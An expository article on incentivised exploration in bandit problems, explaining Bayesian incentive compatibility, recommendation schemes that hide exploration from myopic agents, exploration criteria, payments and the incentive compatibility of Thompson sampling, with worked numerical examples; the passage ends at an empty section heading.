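# Incentivising Exploration by Myopic Agents: Bayesian Incentive Compatibility in Linear Bandits and the Role of Curved Action Sets

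## What is the problem, and what does Bayesian incentive compatibility require?

In incentivised exploration, people arrive one after another, and each picks one of several options whose quality nobody knows for certain, such as restaurants, roads home or drugs in a trial. The group learns which option is best only if some people try the uncertain ones. But each person chooses once and gains nothing from what later people learn, so they prefer whatever looks best at that moment. A central party, such as a website, sees how every earlier choice turned out and can recommend an option to the next person, who is free to ignore it. The question is whether recommendations alone can get people to try the uncertain options often enough, and how many people that takes.

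Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, introduced the model that later work builds on, with the travel site TripAdvisor and the navigation app Waze in mind. Waze learns how long a road takes from the drivers on it, so it needs drivers on every road. Its president has acknowledged that the app sometimes sends someone down a route because it has no information there. If it does that too often, drivers will leave. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, add the example of medical trials, where they consider patients' incentives a major obstacle. A patient who expects the standard drug to work better has little reason to accept the new one, even if future patients would gain a lot from it.

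### Bandits, regret and priors

If the agents could not refuse its recommendations, the central party would face a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In each of T rounds, the gambler picks one machine and sees what it pays, but never what the others would have paid. Picking the machine that looks best so far is exploitation. Picking another one to learn about it is exploration, which usually lowers the payout now and may raise it in later rounds.

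Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best option:

regret(T) = T × (mean reward of the best option) − (expected total reward over the T rounds)

An algorithm that settles on a wrong option has regret proportional to T. One remedy is to try each option a fixed number of times and then stay with the one that has the higher average. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) shows that, with a well-chosen number of trials, this method's regret grows like T^(2/3). Adaptive algorithms, which drop an option once it is clearly worse in the data, reduce this to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 10,000 with the fixed number of trials and 1,000 with an adaptive algorithm.

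The Bayesian version of the problem adds a prior, a probability distribution that describes what people believe about the unknown mean rewards before anyone has tried anything. Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior as data arrive. Suppose a restaurant serves good meals at an unknown rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The expected rate is then 1/2. A bad first meal would lower it to 1/3, and a good one would raise it to 2/3. Bayesian regret averages regret over the prior, while a frequentist regret bound holds for every possible value of the mean rewards.

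### A new agent in every round

In incentivised exploration nobody gambles for a million rounds. Each round belongs to a new agent, who picks once and leaves. Call the central party the principal, and write ℓ*₁, ℓ*₂ and so on for the mean rewards of the options, with ℓ* for the whole vector of them. Before the first round, a draw from a prior that everyone shares fixes ℓ*, and nobody sees the result. Then, for each t from 1 to T:

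1. The principal sends agent t a private recommendation, which may depend on all past choices and rewards and on a random draw of the principal's own.
2. Agent t reads it and picks whichever option she likes.
3. She collects a reward, equal on average to the mean reward of her option, and never comes back.
4. The principal sees what she picked and what she earned. The other agents see neither.

The agent knows the prior, her place in line, and the principal's algorithm, down to its source code, as Sellke (2023) puts it in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*. She does not know what happened to the agents before her. Mansour and colleagues point out that assuming she knows her place in line loses no generality, because an agent who would follow a recommendation in every round when she knows the round would also follow it when unsure of the round.

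No money changes hands, so the principal can influence an agent only through information asymmetry, since it knows past outcomes and the agent does not. As Sellke and Slivkins (2020) explain in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, the principal needs this influence because an agent who explores bears all the downside herself, while the benefit spreads over many later agents. A single round is a game of Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed party chooses what to reveal to influence someone else's decision.

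The model also assumes that the principal commits to its algorithm in advance, and that agents reason by Bayes' rule, care only about expected reward, and follow the recommendation when indifferent. The shared prior is especially important because the designer also uses it to build the algorithm, as *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) notes. Later work relaxes several of these assumptions.

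*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) illustrates the model with two options. Option 1 has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Option 2 has a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each reward is drawn only once and is the same for everyone who tries that option, so a single trial reveals it. Before any trial, the expected reward is 0.5 for option 1 and 0.4 for option 2.

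### The incentive condition

Suppose the principal runs the simplest bandit algorithm on this example, recommending option 1 to agent 1, option 2 to agent 2, and the better option to everyone after that. Agent 2 knows the algorithm, so she knows she would have been told "option 2" whatever agent 1 earned, and she learns nothing from the recommendation. She still expects 0.5 from option 1 and 0.4 from option 2, so she takes option 1, and the principal never gets data on option 2.

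An algorithm avoids this fate if it is Bayesian incentive compatible, or BIC. The condition is that for every round t, every option i that the principal might recommend in that round, and every alternative j,

E[ ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ | agent t receives recommendation i ] ≥ 0

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires that an agent who is recommended option i expect at least as much reward from i as from any other option, given that recommendation. The expectation is taken over the prior, the noise in past rewards and the principal's own randomness, assuming that all earlier agents followed their recommendations. Since the agent cannot see the actual history, she considers all the histories that could have led to this recommendation, weighted by their probability. The recommendation is therefore evidence about the options, and its strength depends on how selectively the principal issues it.

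A relaxed version is useful when exact BIC is too strict a requirement. An algorithm is ε-BIC if the same expectation is at least −ε, so an agent who follows the recommendation loses at most ε in expected reward compared with her best choice.

The comparison with every alternative j matters when there are more than two options. Suppose option 1 always pays 0.5, while options 2 and 3 pay 0.6 and 0.8 if the world is in a good state, which has probability one half, and nothing otherwise. A principal that has learned the state recommends option 2 exactly when the state is good. An agent who obeys gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 she would have got by choosing on her own. But she can infer from the recommendation that the state is good, so she takes option 3 instead. The algorithm is therefore not BIC, even though obeying it is better than acting on the prior alone. Mansour and colleagues also distinguish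 BIC from the weaker requirement that no agent be worse off than she would be without the principal.

It does deliver that promise, though, and the derivation takes one line. Fix an alternative j. For each recommendation i, the BIC condition states that the expected advantage of i over j is non-negative. Multiply each of these inequalities by the probability that agent t receives recommendation i, and add them up. The sum is the expected reward of the recommended option minus the expected reward of j, so

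E[ reward of the option recommended to agent t ] ≥ E[ ℓ*ⱼ ] for every j

Let j be the option that looks best under the prior. Then every agent, including one whom the principal uses for exploration, does at least as well on average as she would have by following the prior alone. In the example, each agent's expected reward is at least 0.5. Mansour and colleagues interpret this as a fairness guarantee, which matters in settings such as medical trials, where no payment fully makes up for a bad outcome. The average is over the prior and everything that might have happened before the agent arrives, so particular agents can still do badly. For instance, someone who tries option 2 when it is worthless gets nothing.

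### Why a bare recommendation is enough

Kremer and colleagues showed that in this model the principal loses nothing by only recommending a single option, rather than showing reviews, star ratings and averages as a real website does. The argument is a form of the revelation principle, which goes back to the economist Roger Myerson.

Suppose the principal can send any messages it likes, including the whole record of past choices and rewards. We can group the messages agent t might receive by the option each would lead her to pick. For every message m in group i, option i is her best choice, so E[ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ | m] ≥ 0 for every j. The inequality still holds when averaged over all the messages in group i. If the principal now sends only the label i, the agent learns that her message would have come from group i, and by the averaged inequality option i is still her best choice. She therefore picks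 the same option as she would have with the full message. The same holds for every agent in turn, so the principal ends up with the same rewards and the same data.

The argument also shows why a principal may gain by revealing less. With detailed messages, the inequality has to hold for each message separately. With labels, it has to hold only on average over the cases that receive the same label, so strong evidence for option i in some cases can make up for weak evidence in others. In the example, if agent 2 sees what agent 1 earned, she switches to option 2 whenever that payoff was below 0.4. If she sees only the label "option 2", she infers that the payoff was between 0 and 0.4, or 0.2 on average, which is less than the 0.4 she expects from option 2. She would comply even if the evidence were weaker, so the principal can explore by also recommending option 2 after some payoffs above 0.4.

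This result greatly simplifies the theory, because researchers need not design messages and can treat a BIC algorithm as an ordinary bandit algorithm with one extra constraint. However, it assumes idealised agents and leaves out some reactions that real people may have. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, warns that people may be reluctant to follow a recommendation without supporting evidence, or may dislike being singled out for exploration.

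### Why telling everyone everything fails

Full disclosure is the obvious policy and is honest and easy to run, but it leads agents to exploit in every round and explore only by accident. By the pile argument, it corresponds to the BIC algorithm that always recommends the option with the highest posterior mean.

In the two-option example, agent 1 takes option 1, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and everyone learns the payoff. If it is below 0.4, agent 2 tries option 2, both payoffs become public, and everyone from agent 3 onwards takes the better option. If it is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.6, agent 2 also takes option 1. This reveals nothing new, so every later agent does the same and nobody ever tries option 2.

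The loss is easy to work out. When agents get stuck, the payoff of option 1 lies somewhere between 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.7. With probability 0.4 the untested option 2 would have paid 1, which is 0.3 more on average. Each agent from the third onwards therefore loses

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072

on average, for ever. The best option is worth 0.7 in expectation, and full disclosure delivers 0.628. Complete secrecy is worse still, since every agent then takes option 1 and gets 0.5. Compare a principal with the power to command. It would order agent 1 to take option 1 and agent 2 to take option 2, at an expected loss of 0.2 and 0.3, and after that nobody would lose anything. With a million agents, its total regret is 0.5, and that of full disclosure is about 72,000. Recommendations alone can come much closer to the first figure than to the second: Chakarov and colleagues adapt a scheme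 of Kremer and colleagues that gets both options tried within three rounds.

The failure does not depend on the numbers chosen here. For any two options with rewards between 0 and 1, and any prior, the probability that fully informed agents never try option 2 is at least the gap between the two prior means. Slivkins credits this theorem to Mark Sellke. The proof tracks the expected lead of option 1 over option 2, given the data so far, until the first agent picks option 2 or the agents run out. A Bayesian cannot expect her beliefs to drift in a known direction, so the lead at that stopping point, averaged over all histories, equals the prior gap. In histories where an agent picks option 2, the lead at that moment is zero or negative, because otherwise she would have picked option 1. In the remaining histories it is at most 1. The average can therefore equal the prior gap only if the probability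 of the remaining histories is at least as large as that gap.

In the example, the lead starts at 0.1. With probability 0.6 it rises to 0.3 on average, and with probability 0.4 it falls to −0.2 on average, so its expected value is still 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.1. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the failure probability, and the true value is 0.6, so the bound can be quite loose. It still has a corollary that if the two mean rewards are independent and each has a positive density on the whole interval from 0 to 1, the Bayesian regret of full disclosure grows in proportion to T.

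Myopic agents can still get stuck on a worse option when rewards are noisy and they start with a little data. In the classic example, each of two options pays 0 or 1 at random, and agents start with one observation of each. If the better option paid 0 and the other paid 1, agents who compare averages will never return to the better one, because its average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that such failures have a substantial probability even after many initial samples, and that they are typical when there is a finite list of unrelated options. The main known exception is when agents' preferences differ enough that some try the neglected options for their own reasons, though the results that establish this rely on fairly strong assumptions.

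### When options are vectors

So far a trial of one option has taught the principal nothing about the others, unless the prior happens to link them. Real options often share features. Two restaurants may serve similar food at similar prices, and a visit to one is then informative about the other. The linear bandit captures this by describing each option as a vector of d numbers. The action set is the set of all vectors from which an agent may choose, and it can be infinite. Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, write the reward of action A as

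reward = ⟨A, ℓ*⟩ + noise

where ℓ* is an unknown vector, also with d entries, and ⟨A, ℓ*⟩ is the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up. The entries of ℓ* are the values of the features. A plain list of d unrelated options is the special case in which action i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that its mean reward is just ℓ*ᵢ.

Suppose d = 2, the action set is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the true parameter is ℓ* = (0.6, 0.8). The action (1, 0) earns 0.6 on average and (0, 1) earns 0.8. The best action is the unit vector in the direction of ℓ*, which here is ℓ* itself, and it earns 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the action set were instead the square with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the best action would be the corner (0, 1). The disc contains infinitely many actions, but two noiseless trials, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to work out the reward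 of every one.

Myopic agents may never supply the second trial. Suppose that under the prior ℓ*₁ has mean 0.3 and can be negative, while ℓ*₂ is distributed symmetrically about zero for every value of ℓ*₁. Agent 1 expects ℓ* to be (0.3, 0) and picks (1, 0). Under full disclosure, agent 2 learns that ℓ*₁ is 0.6, still expects ℓ*₂ to be zero, and also picks (1, 0). Every later agent does the same and gets 0.6 when 1 was possible. If rewards are noisy, some agents might believe that ℓ*₁ is negative and switch to (−1, 0), but that action lies on the same horizontal line and reveals just as little about ℓ*₂.

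For linear rewards the BIC condition reads

E[ ⟨ℓ*, A − A′⟩ | A⁽ᵗ⁾ = A ] ≥ 0 for every A′ in the action set

where A⁽ᵗ⁾ is the action that the principal recommends to agent t. Because the inner product is linear, the agent needs only one thing from the recommendation, namely her updated expectation of the vector ℓ*. She then takes the action that has the largest inner product with it. In the disc example, data from the horizontal line cannot move her expectation of ℓ*₂ away from zero, so after any recommendation based on such data she expects ℓ* to be (m, 0) for some number m. She then expects nothing from (0, 1) and |m| from the better end of the horizontal line. She will accept (0, 1) as an exact BIC recommendation only if m is zero, and an ε-BIC algorithm may recommend it as long as |m| is at most ε.

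## How can a principal get myopic agents to explore at all?

If the principal hides agent 1's payoff, it can get agent 2 to try option 2 in some cases where she would refuse if she knew that payoff, as long as following the recommendation is good enough on average. Kremer and colleagues worked out how much exploration a principal can induce this way when there are two options with fixed payoffs.

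### Solving the two-option example

In the earlier example, option 1's payoff is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and option 2's payoff is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Both payoffs are fixed once drawn, so one trial of an option reveals its payoff.

Agent 1 takes option 1, as she would without any advice. The principal learns its payoff, x, and recommends option 2 to agent 2 if x is at most 0.8. If agent 2 hears "option 2", she infers that x is between 0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.4. She also expects 0.4 from option 2, so she is indifferent and follows the recommendation. With any higher cutoff, the average would exceed 0.4 and she would refuse. If she hears "option 1", she infers that x is 0.9 on average and takes option 1. The probability that agent 2 tries option 2 is now 0.8, twice what it was under full disclosure.

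The principal recommends option 2 to agent 3 in two situations:

- Agent 2 tried option 2 and it paid 1. This has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and option 2 is then better by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on average.
- Nobody has tried option 2 yet, because x was above 0.8. This has probability 0.2, and option 2 is then worse by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average.

Agent 3 does not know which situation she is in. Following the recommendation gives her an expected gain of 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192 from the first situation and an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from the second, so she follows it. If the principal recommends option 1 instead, she knows that option 2 paid nothing. After three agents the principal knows both payoffs, and everyone from agent 4 onwards gets the better option.

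The table compares this scheme with full disclosure and with a principal that can give orders. The first four numeric columns show expected rewards, and the last shows the total regret for a million agents.

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 onwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.628 | 0.628 | about 72,000 |
| Recommendations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.7 | 0.508 |
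| Orders | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The agents' total reward is only 0.008 lower under recommendations than under orders. Every agent gets at least 0.5 when the principal can only recommend, but orders leave agent 2 with less than the 0.5 she could get by choosing for herself.

Agent 2's indifference is a weak point, since a real person might break the tie the other way. Chakarov and colleagues avoid the problem with a cutoff of 0.799, which makes her strictly prefer option 2 and changes almost nothing else.

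### The optimal policy when payoffs are fixed

The calculation for agent 3 works for any two independent options with fixed payoffs. Suppose option 1 looks better under the prior. An agent who hears "option 2" weighs two quantities:

- the gain, which is the average of ℓ*₂ − ℓ*₁ over the cases where an earlier agent has tried option 2 and it proved better, times the probability of those cases;
- the loss, which is the average of ℓ*₁ − E[ℓ*₂] over the cases where she is the first to try option 2, times the probability of those cases.

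The agent follows a recommendation of option 2 if the gain is at least as large as the loss. She then also follows a recommendation of option 1. Option 1 is better on average over all cases, so if option 2 is at least as good on average in the cases where the principal recommends it, option 1 must be better on average in the rest.

Kremer and colleagues proved that the principal's best policy uses a series of rising cutoffs. Agent 2 tries option 2 if option 1 yielded less than the first cutoff, agent 3 tries it if option 1 yielded between the first and second cutoffs, and so on. The principal starts with the low payoffs because an explorer then gives up less, so the same gain can offset the loss in more cases. Option 2 is also more likely to beat a low payoff, which increases the gain the principal can offer to later agents.

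Exploration takes longer when option 2 looks worse. Suppose it pays 1 with probability only 0.1. Agent 2 will accept it only if the cutoff is at most 0.2. Agent 3's gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, which raises the cutoff to about 0.31. Agent 4's gain is larger because the principal now knows more, and the cutoff rises to 0.41. After that, the cutoff rises in steps that shrink from about 0.09 to about 0.06, and agent 13 tries option 2 in any remaining cases.

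The number of explorers is always finite and does not depend on T. The losses of the explorers after agent 2 add up to the difference between the two prior means, because agent 2's expected loss is zero and together the explorers cover every possible payoff of option 1. Each of these agents gains at least as much as agent 3, so the number needed after agent 2 is at most the difference in prior means divided by agent 3's gain, rounded up. In the harder example this bound is 0.4 / 0.018, or 23 agents, and the actual number is 11. In the original example it is 0.1 / 0.192, so one agent is enough. Since total regret stays bounded, the average loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

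When there are few agents, the principal should sometimes leave option 2 untried. If there are only ten agents in the original example, agent 3 should explore only when option 1's reward was between 0.8 and about 0.84. Above that, the seven agents after her could not gain enough to make up for her loss. With a million agents, the principal would explore unless option 1's reward was more than 0.9999985.

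Agents who do not know their place in line are easier to persuade to explore. Kremer and colleagues consider drivers who know only whether they are on the road before, during or after rush hour. Each driver could be anywhere in her group, so she is unlikely to be the explorer, and the principal can ask for more exploration. Larger groups give better results, and if agents know nothing about their place, the principal can do as well as if it gave orders. In the original example, an agent who hears "option 2" under that policy expects to lose 0.1 if she is second in line and to gain 0.2 if she is later, so a line of three is long enough.

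Few exact solutions of this kind exist. Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, found the optimal policy for a continuous-time model in which consumers and information arrive steadily, but their model also has only two options, each either good or bad. Bimpikis, Papanastasiou and Savva (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Exploration*, discount later rewards. Their optimal policy for two options is too hard to compute in general, so they propose a heuristic. Most later work develops BIC algorithms whose regret is close to that of the best bandit algorithms, rather than exactly optimal policies.

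### Hiding exploration when rewards are noisy

In practice, the principal usually needs many observations of each option, because even a good restaurant sometimes serves a bad meal. Kremer and colleagues adapted their cutoffs to noisy rewards by giving the same recommendation to blocks of about T^(2/3) agents. Regret then grows roughly like T^(2/3), as it does for the bandit algorithm that tries each option a fixed number of times.

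Mansour and colleagues reduced this to about √T, and their method handles any fixed number of options. It starts from a simple procedure for two options:

1. Recommend option 1 to the first agents, and work out from their rewards which option now has the higher expected reward. Call it the exploit option.
2. Divide the following agents into phases of L agents each.
3. In each phase, pick one agent at random and recommend option 2 to her. Recommend the exploit option to everyone else.

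An agent who is recommended option 2 doesn't know whether the principal picked her to explore or option 2 is the exploit option. If L is large enough, the second explanation is so much more likely that she follows the recommendation.

An example shows how large L has to be. Option 1 is the restaurant from the earlier Bayes' rule example, where every rate of good meals from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and a good meal is worth 1. Option 2 is another restaurant with an expected rate of 0.4. The principal looks at a single meal at restaurant 1, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If it was bad, the expected rate there falls to 1/3, and restaurant 2 is ahead by 1/15. If it was good, the expected rate rises to 2/3, and restaurant 2 is behind by 4/15. An agent who hears "restaurant 2" therefore has an expected gain of 1/2 × 1/15 = 1/30 from the cases where it is the exploit option. Her expected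 loss from the other cases is 1/2 × 1/L × 4/15, since she goes there only if she is the one agent in L. The gain and loss are equal when L = 4.

In general, let G be the average lead of option 2 after the first observations, counting it as zero whenever option 2 is behind. The procedure is BIC if

L ≥ 1 + E[ℓ*₁ − ℓ*₂] / G

In the restaurant example, this gives a minimum phase length of 1 + 0.1 / (1/30) = 4 agents. More initial data makes agents easier to persuade, because the principal's estimate of option 1 can move further from the prior, which increases G. With unlimited observations of restaurant 1, G would be 0.08 and phases of three agents would be long enough.

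The explorer's position in the phase has to be random. If the principal always picked the first agent of each phase, that agent would know she was the explorer, since she knows the algorithm and her place in line. Because the exploit option depends only on the initial observations of option 1, every phase looks the same to the agents, and L never has to grow. To get 100 observations of each restaurant in the example, the principal needs 100 agents at the start and 100 phases of four, or 500 agents in all.

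An exploit step, as later work calls it, recommends the best option given some fixed piece of the principal's information. This is always BIC, because the recommended option is best for each possible value of that information and so also on average. Slivkins calls the general technique of mixing a recommendation that agents would refuse into a larger number that they would accept "hidden persuasion".

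### Turning any bandit algorithm into a BIC one

The same trick can hide more than a single untried option. Mansour and colleagues use it to convert any bandit algorithm 𝒜 into a BIC one, without needing to know how 𝒜 works.

The conversion first collects a fixed number of observations of each option, one option at a time, in order of prior mean. To collect observations of option 3, for example, the principal hides the agents who are recommended it among others who are recommended the better of options 1 and 2. The principal then divides the remaining rounds into phases of L agents. In each phase, it recommends 𝒜's next choice to one random agent and feeds her reward back into 𝒜. It recommends to everyone else in the phase the option that looks best given all the data from earlier phases.

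For this to be BIC, every option must have a reasonable chance of looking best. Suppose that, once there is enough data, each option has a probability of at least ρ of leading all the others by at least τ. Then it is enough that

L ≥ 2 + (expected reward of the best option − lowest prior mean) / (τ × ρ)

The cost of the conversion follows from comparing the agents within a phase. The principal chooses the exploit option using all the data that 𝒜 has and more, so the agents who receive it do at least as well on average as the one who receives 𝒜's choice. A phase of L agents therefore loses at most L times what 𝒜 loses in a single step. Since 𝒜 takes only one step per phase, it goes through T/L steps in total, and

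Bayesian regret of the BIC version over T rounds ≤ L × (Bayesian regret of 𝒜 over T/L rounds) + cost of the initial observations

If the regret of 𝒜 grows like √T, the first term is √L times as large as it would be without incentives, so phases of 100 agents make it ten times as large. Overall, regret is C × √T, where the constant C depends on the prior and the number of options but not on T. No algorithm, BIC or not, can improve on √T in the worst case, so requiring BIC increases only the constant.

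Mansour and colleagues built a second algorithm, which tries all the remaining options in turn and drops those that fall clearly behind. Its regret bound is frequentist, and the prior affects it mainly through an additive constant.

The conversion is useful for more than minimising regret, because 𝒜 can have any purpose. A regulator might want to identify the worst treatments in order to ban them, although patients would never choose those treatments themselves. The conversion would get patients to try them as often as 𝒜 requires, but L times more slowly. A vendor could use it to favour higher-margin products. The 2020 journal version by Mansour and colleagues also covers agents with different observable characteristics and actions that reveal only part of what the principal wants to know.

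### Why the constant can be exponential

The constant depends on how often the evidence favours an option that looked bad at first, and this can be very rare. Suppose there are two options, the mean reward of option 1 has a normal prior, and the principal has unlimited data on option 1. If option 2's prior mean is one standard deviation below option 1's, the formula for L gives phases of about 13 agents. At three standard deviations the phases need about 7,900 agents, and at five about 94 million. Mansour and colleagues note that the constant has no upper limit even with two options.

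It also grows with the number of options, because an agent who hears "option i" compares it with all the others. Suppose that n restaurants each have a rate drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and one more has an expected rate of 0.4. The principal wants agents to try the last one. It becomes the exploit option only when every one of the other n has turned out worse than 0.4, and the probability of that is 0.4 to the power n. Even with unlimited data on the other restaurants, the corresponding phase length is

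1 + 0.1 × (n + 1) / 0.4^(n+1)

This is 2.25 for one competitor, as before, about 26,000 for ten, and about 480 million for twenty. Each extra competitor multiplies it by roughly 2.5, although every restaurant has the same modest prior and none is hard to beat on its own.

These figures are requirements of this method of hiding exploration, not lower bounds for every BIC algorithm. Mansour and colleagues conjectured that incentives make exponential dependence on the number of options unavoidable. Sellke and Slivkins later showed that for many common priors a principal can avoid this dependence by starting with a small amount of exploration and increasing it exponentially.

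### Options that no agent will ever try

For some priors, a BIC principal can never get agents to explore, however long it waits. This happens if option 1 in the original example instead pays between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely, and option 2 is unchanged. Option 2 still has a 40% chance of paying 1 and being the better choice. But when the principal first recommends option 2, all the data so far come from option 1, so the estimate for option 2 is still 0.4. Option 1 is worth at least 0.5 whatever the principal has seen, so the agent refuses, and so does every agent after her for the same reason. Each agent loses 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 on average, which is 100,000 for a million agents. A principal that could give orders would lose 0.55 in total.

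Sellke and Slivkins turned this into an exact criterion for options with independent mean rewards. They call it pairwise non-dominance. Option i satisfies it if

P( ℓ*ⱼ < E[ℓ*ᵢ] ) > 0 for every other option j

Each competitor must have some chance of being worse than option i is expected to be. In the modified example, option 2 fails this test because option 1 is never below 0.4. Sellke and Slivkins proved that a BIC algorithm can explore an option if and only if the option passes, apart from a technical exception for options whose mean can only be 1 or one other value. They also showed that a single algorithm can explore all the passing options within a fixed number of rounds, and that the principal can leave out the others.

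The criterion compares options in pairs, but the principal has to make option i look better than all of its competitors at once. When the options are independent, this can make exploration harder but not impossible. If each competitor can disappoint, they all can with positive probability, though the restaurant example shows that this probability may be tiny.

When rewards are correlated, passing the pairwise test is no longer enough. Mansour and colleagues give the example of two options for which ℓ*₁ is independent of the difference ℓ*₁ − ℓ*₂. This could describe two branches of a restaurant chain, where the second is expected to be slightly worse than the first by an amount unrelated to the first one's quality. A run of bad meals at the first branch lowers expectations of both equally, so the first stays ahead and the principal never has grounds for sending anyone to the second. For two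 options, Mansour and colleagues show that no algorithm can get agents who need a strict preference to try option 2 unless some amount of data on option 1 could make them expect more from option 2. Correlations of this kind are normal in linear bandits, where options share features.

### Paying agents instead

The principal could also pay agents to explore. Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2014), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, studied this in a Bayesian model where everyone sees the full history. The principal therefore has no information advantage, and offers agents money to choose particular options.

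In the original example, if agent 2 sees that option 1 yielded x, and x is above 0.4, she needs a payment of x − 0.4 to try option 2. This costs the principal 0.18 on average. If she does not see x, she expects to lose only 0.1 by trying option 2, so a payment of 0.1 is enough whatever x was. Secrecy lowers the cost because her expected loss averages over all values of x, including those below 0.4, where she would prefer option 2 anyway. If the principal is willing to wait for agent 3, it can explore without paying.

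Kremer and colleagues conclude that a principal with some money and private information should spend all of it on agent 2 and leave the scheme unchanged for everyone else. With enough money, the principal can do as well as if it could give agents orders. In the original example, a payment of 0.1 would reduce total regret only from 0.508 to 0.5. Money is more useful in the harder example, where a payment of 0.4 to agent 2 replaces gradual exploration by eleven further agents. It also works in the modified example, where option 1 always yields at least 0.5 and secrecy alone achieves nothing.

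Payments can become large when the history is public and exploration continues over many rounds. Sellke describes two later papers on linear rewards in which agents compare simple averages of past rewards. In that setting, total payments of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, are enough. With a million agents, √T is 1,000. A principal with private information needs to pay only for the initial data. Once it has enough, a standard learning algorithm is BIC without further payments, so the total does not depend on T. Sellke cautions that the two lines of work make different assumptions, so the totals are not directly comparable.

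Mansour and colleagues also object to payments on practical grounds, because payments change who takes part. Paying patients to join a medical trial attracts poorer patients, and discounts on a new service attract customers who care most about price, so the results may not apply to the whole population. Statistical corrections exist, but recommendations that people follow in their own interest are less prone to this problem.

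## Why do agents follow Thompson sampling once enough data is in?

The conversion by Mansour and colleagues hides each choice of a bandit algorithm among L − 1 exploit recommendations, so the algorithm learns L times more slowly. Sellke and Slivkins showed that Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, needs no hiding once the principal has a fixed number of observations of each option. From then on, the principal can recommend Thompson sampling's choice to every agent, even when that choice is exploratory, and every agent will follow. They first circulated the result in 2020 and published the journal version in 2023. Thompson sampling was the first off-the-shelf algorithm proved to be BIC, as earlier BIC algorithms were all custom-built.

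### One round of Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the algorithm in 1933. Each round has four steps:

1. Use Bayes' rule to work out the posterior distribution of the mean rewards, given all the data so far.
2. Draw one random vector ℓ′ from that posterior.
3. Recommend the option that would be best if ℓ′ were the truth.
4. Observe the reward and add it to the data.

Suppose there are two restaurants, and for each, every rate of good meals was equally likely at the start. Restaurant 1 has served three good meals and one bad one, so its expected rate is 2/3. Restaurant 2 has served one good and one bad, so its expected rate is 1/2. The principal draws a rate for each restaurant from its posterior and gets, say, 0.58 and 0.63, so it recommends restaurant 2.

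Another draw could have favoured restaurant 1. Restaurant 2 comes out ahead with probability 2/7, which is the posterior probability that it is the better restaurant. A good meal there raises this probability to about 0.40, and a bad one lowers it to about 0.17. Thompson sampling therefore keeps trying an option while it has a reasonable chance of being the best, and gradually drops it otherwise.

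An agent who could see these six meals would refuse to go to restaurant 2. She follows the recommendation only because she does not know which history led to it.

### How much data is enough

Sellke and Slivkins assume that the mean rewards of the K options are independent under the prior. Their theorem uses two numbers, which depend only on the prior:

- g is the smallest value, over all pairs of options, of E[max(ℓ*ᵢ − ℓ*ⱼ, 0)]. This is the average lead of option i over option j, counting it as zero when i is behind.
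- δ is the probability that option i is the best of all, for whichever option has the smallest such probability.

Suppose a BIC algorithm is certain to collect at least

N = C × log(1/δ) / g²

observations of each option by some round T₀ fixed in advance, where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Then running that algorithm for T₀ rounds and Thompson sampling from then on is BIC.

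Suppose restaurant 1 is new, with every rate of good meals equally likely, and restaurant 2 started the same way but has served one good meal and two bad ones, so its expected rate is 0.4. Restaurant 2 is the better one with probability 0.4, and its average lead, counted as zero when it is worse, is 0.1. The formula then gives N = C × 92.

The number of options affects N mainly through δ. With ten new restaurants instead of one, restaurant 2 is the best with probability 1/91, and N rises to C × 451. With twenty, the probability is 1/506, and N is C × 623. For the same twenty restaurants, the conversion by Mansour and colleagues needs phases of about 18,000 agents, even with unlimited data, because its phase length is inversely proportional to the probability that an option is clearly the best. But N depends only on the logarithm of such a probability.

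In general, N grows at most linearly with K if the priors come from a fixed, finite list and satisfy pairwise non-dominance. When options are independent, an option's probability of beating all the others is at least the product of its probabilities of beating each one separately. Each of those pairwise probabilities is at least g, so δ is at least g^K, and log(1/δ) is at most K × log(1/g).

The growth is only logarithmic for Beta priors with bounded parameters. Beta distributions are the beliefs that result from starting with every rate equally likely and then seeing some good and bad meals, as in the example. If the parameters are at most M, δ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/K, because even a restaurant with a poor record has some chance of being nearly perfect, and then it can beat any number of rivals. A restaurant whose rate can never exceed 0.8 is the best only if every new competitor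 also falls below 0.8, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the number of competitors.

Sellke and Slivkins suggest that, in the logarithmic case, a platform could fund the first data by charging each restaurant an entry fee to be listed. The fee would only have to grow like log K. However, their lower bound on g shrinks exponentially with M, so N may be very large when agents start with strong beliefs.

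### Why the agent agrees

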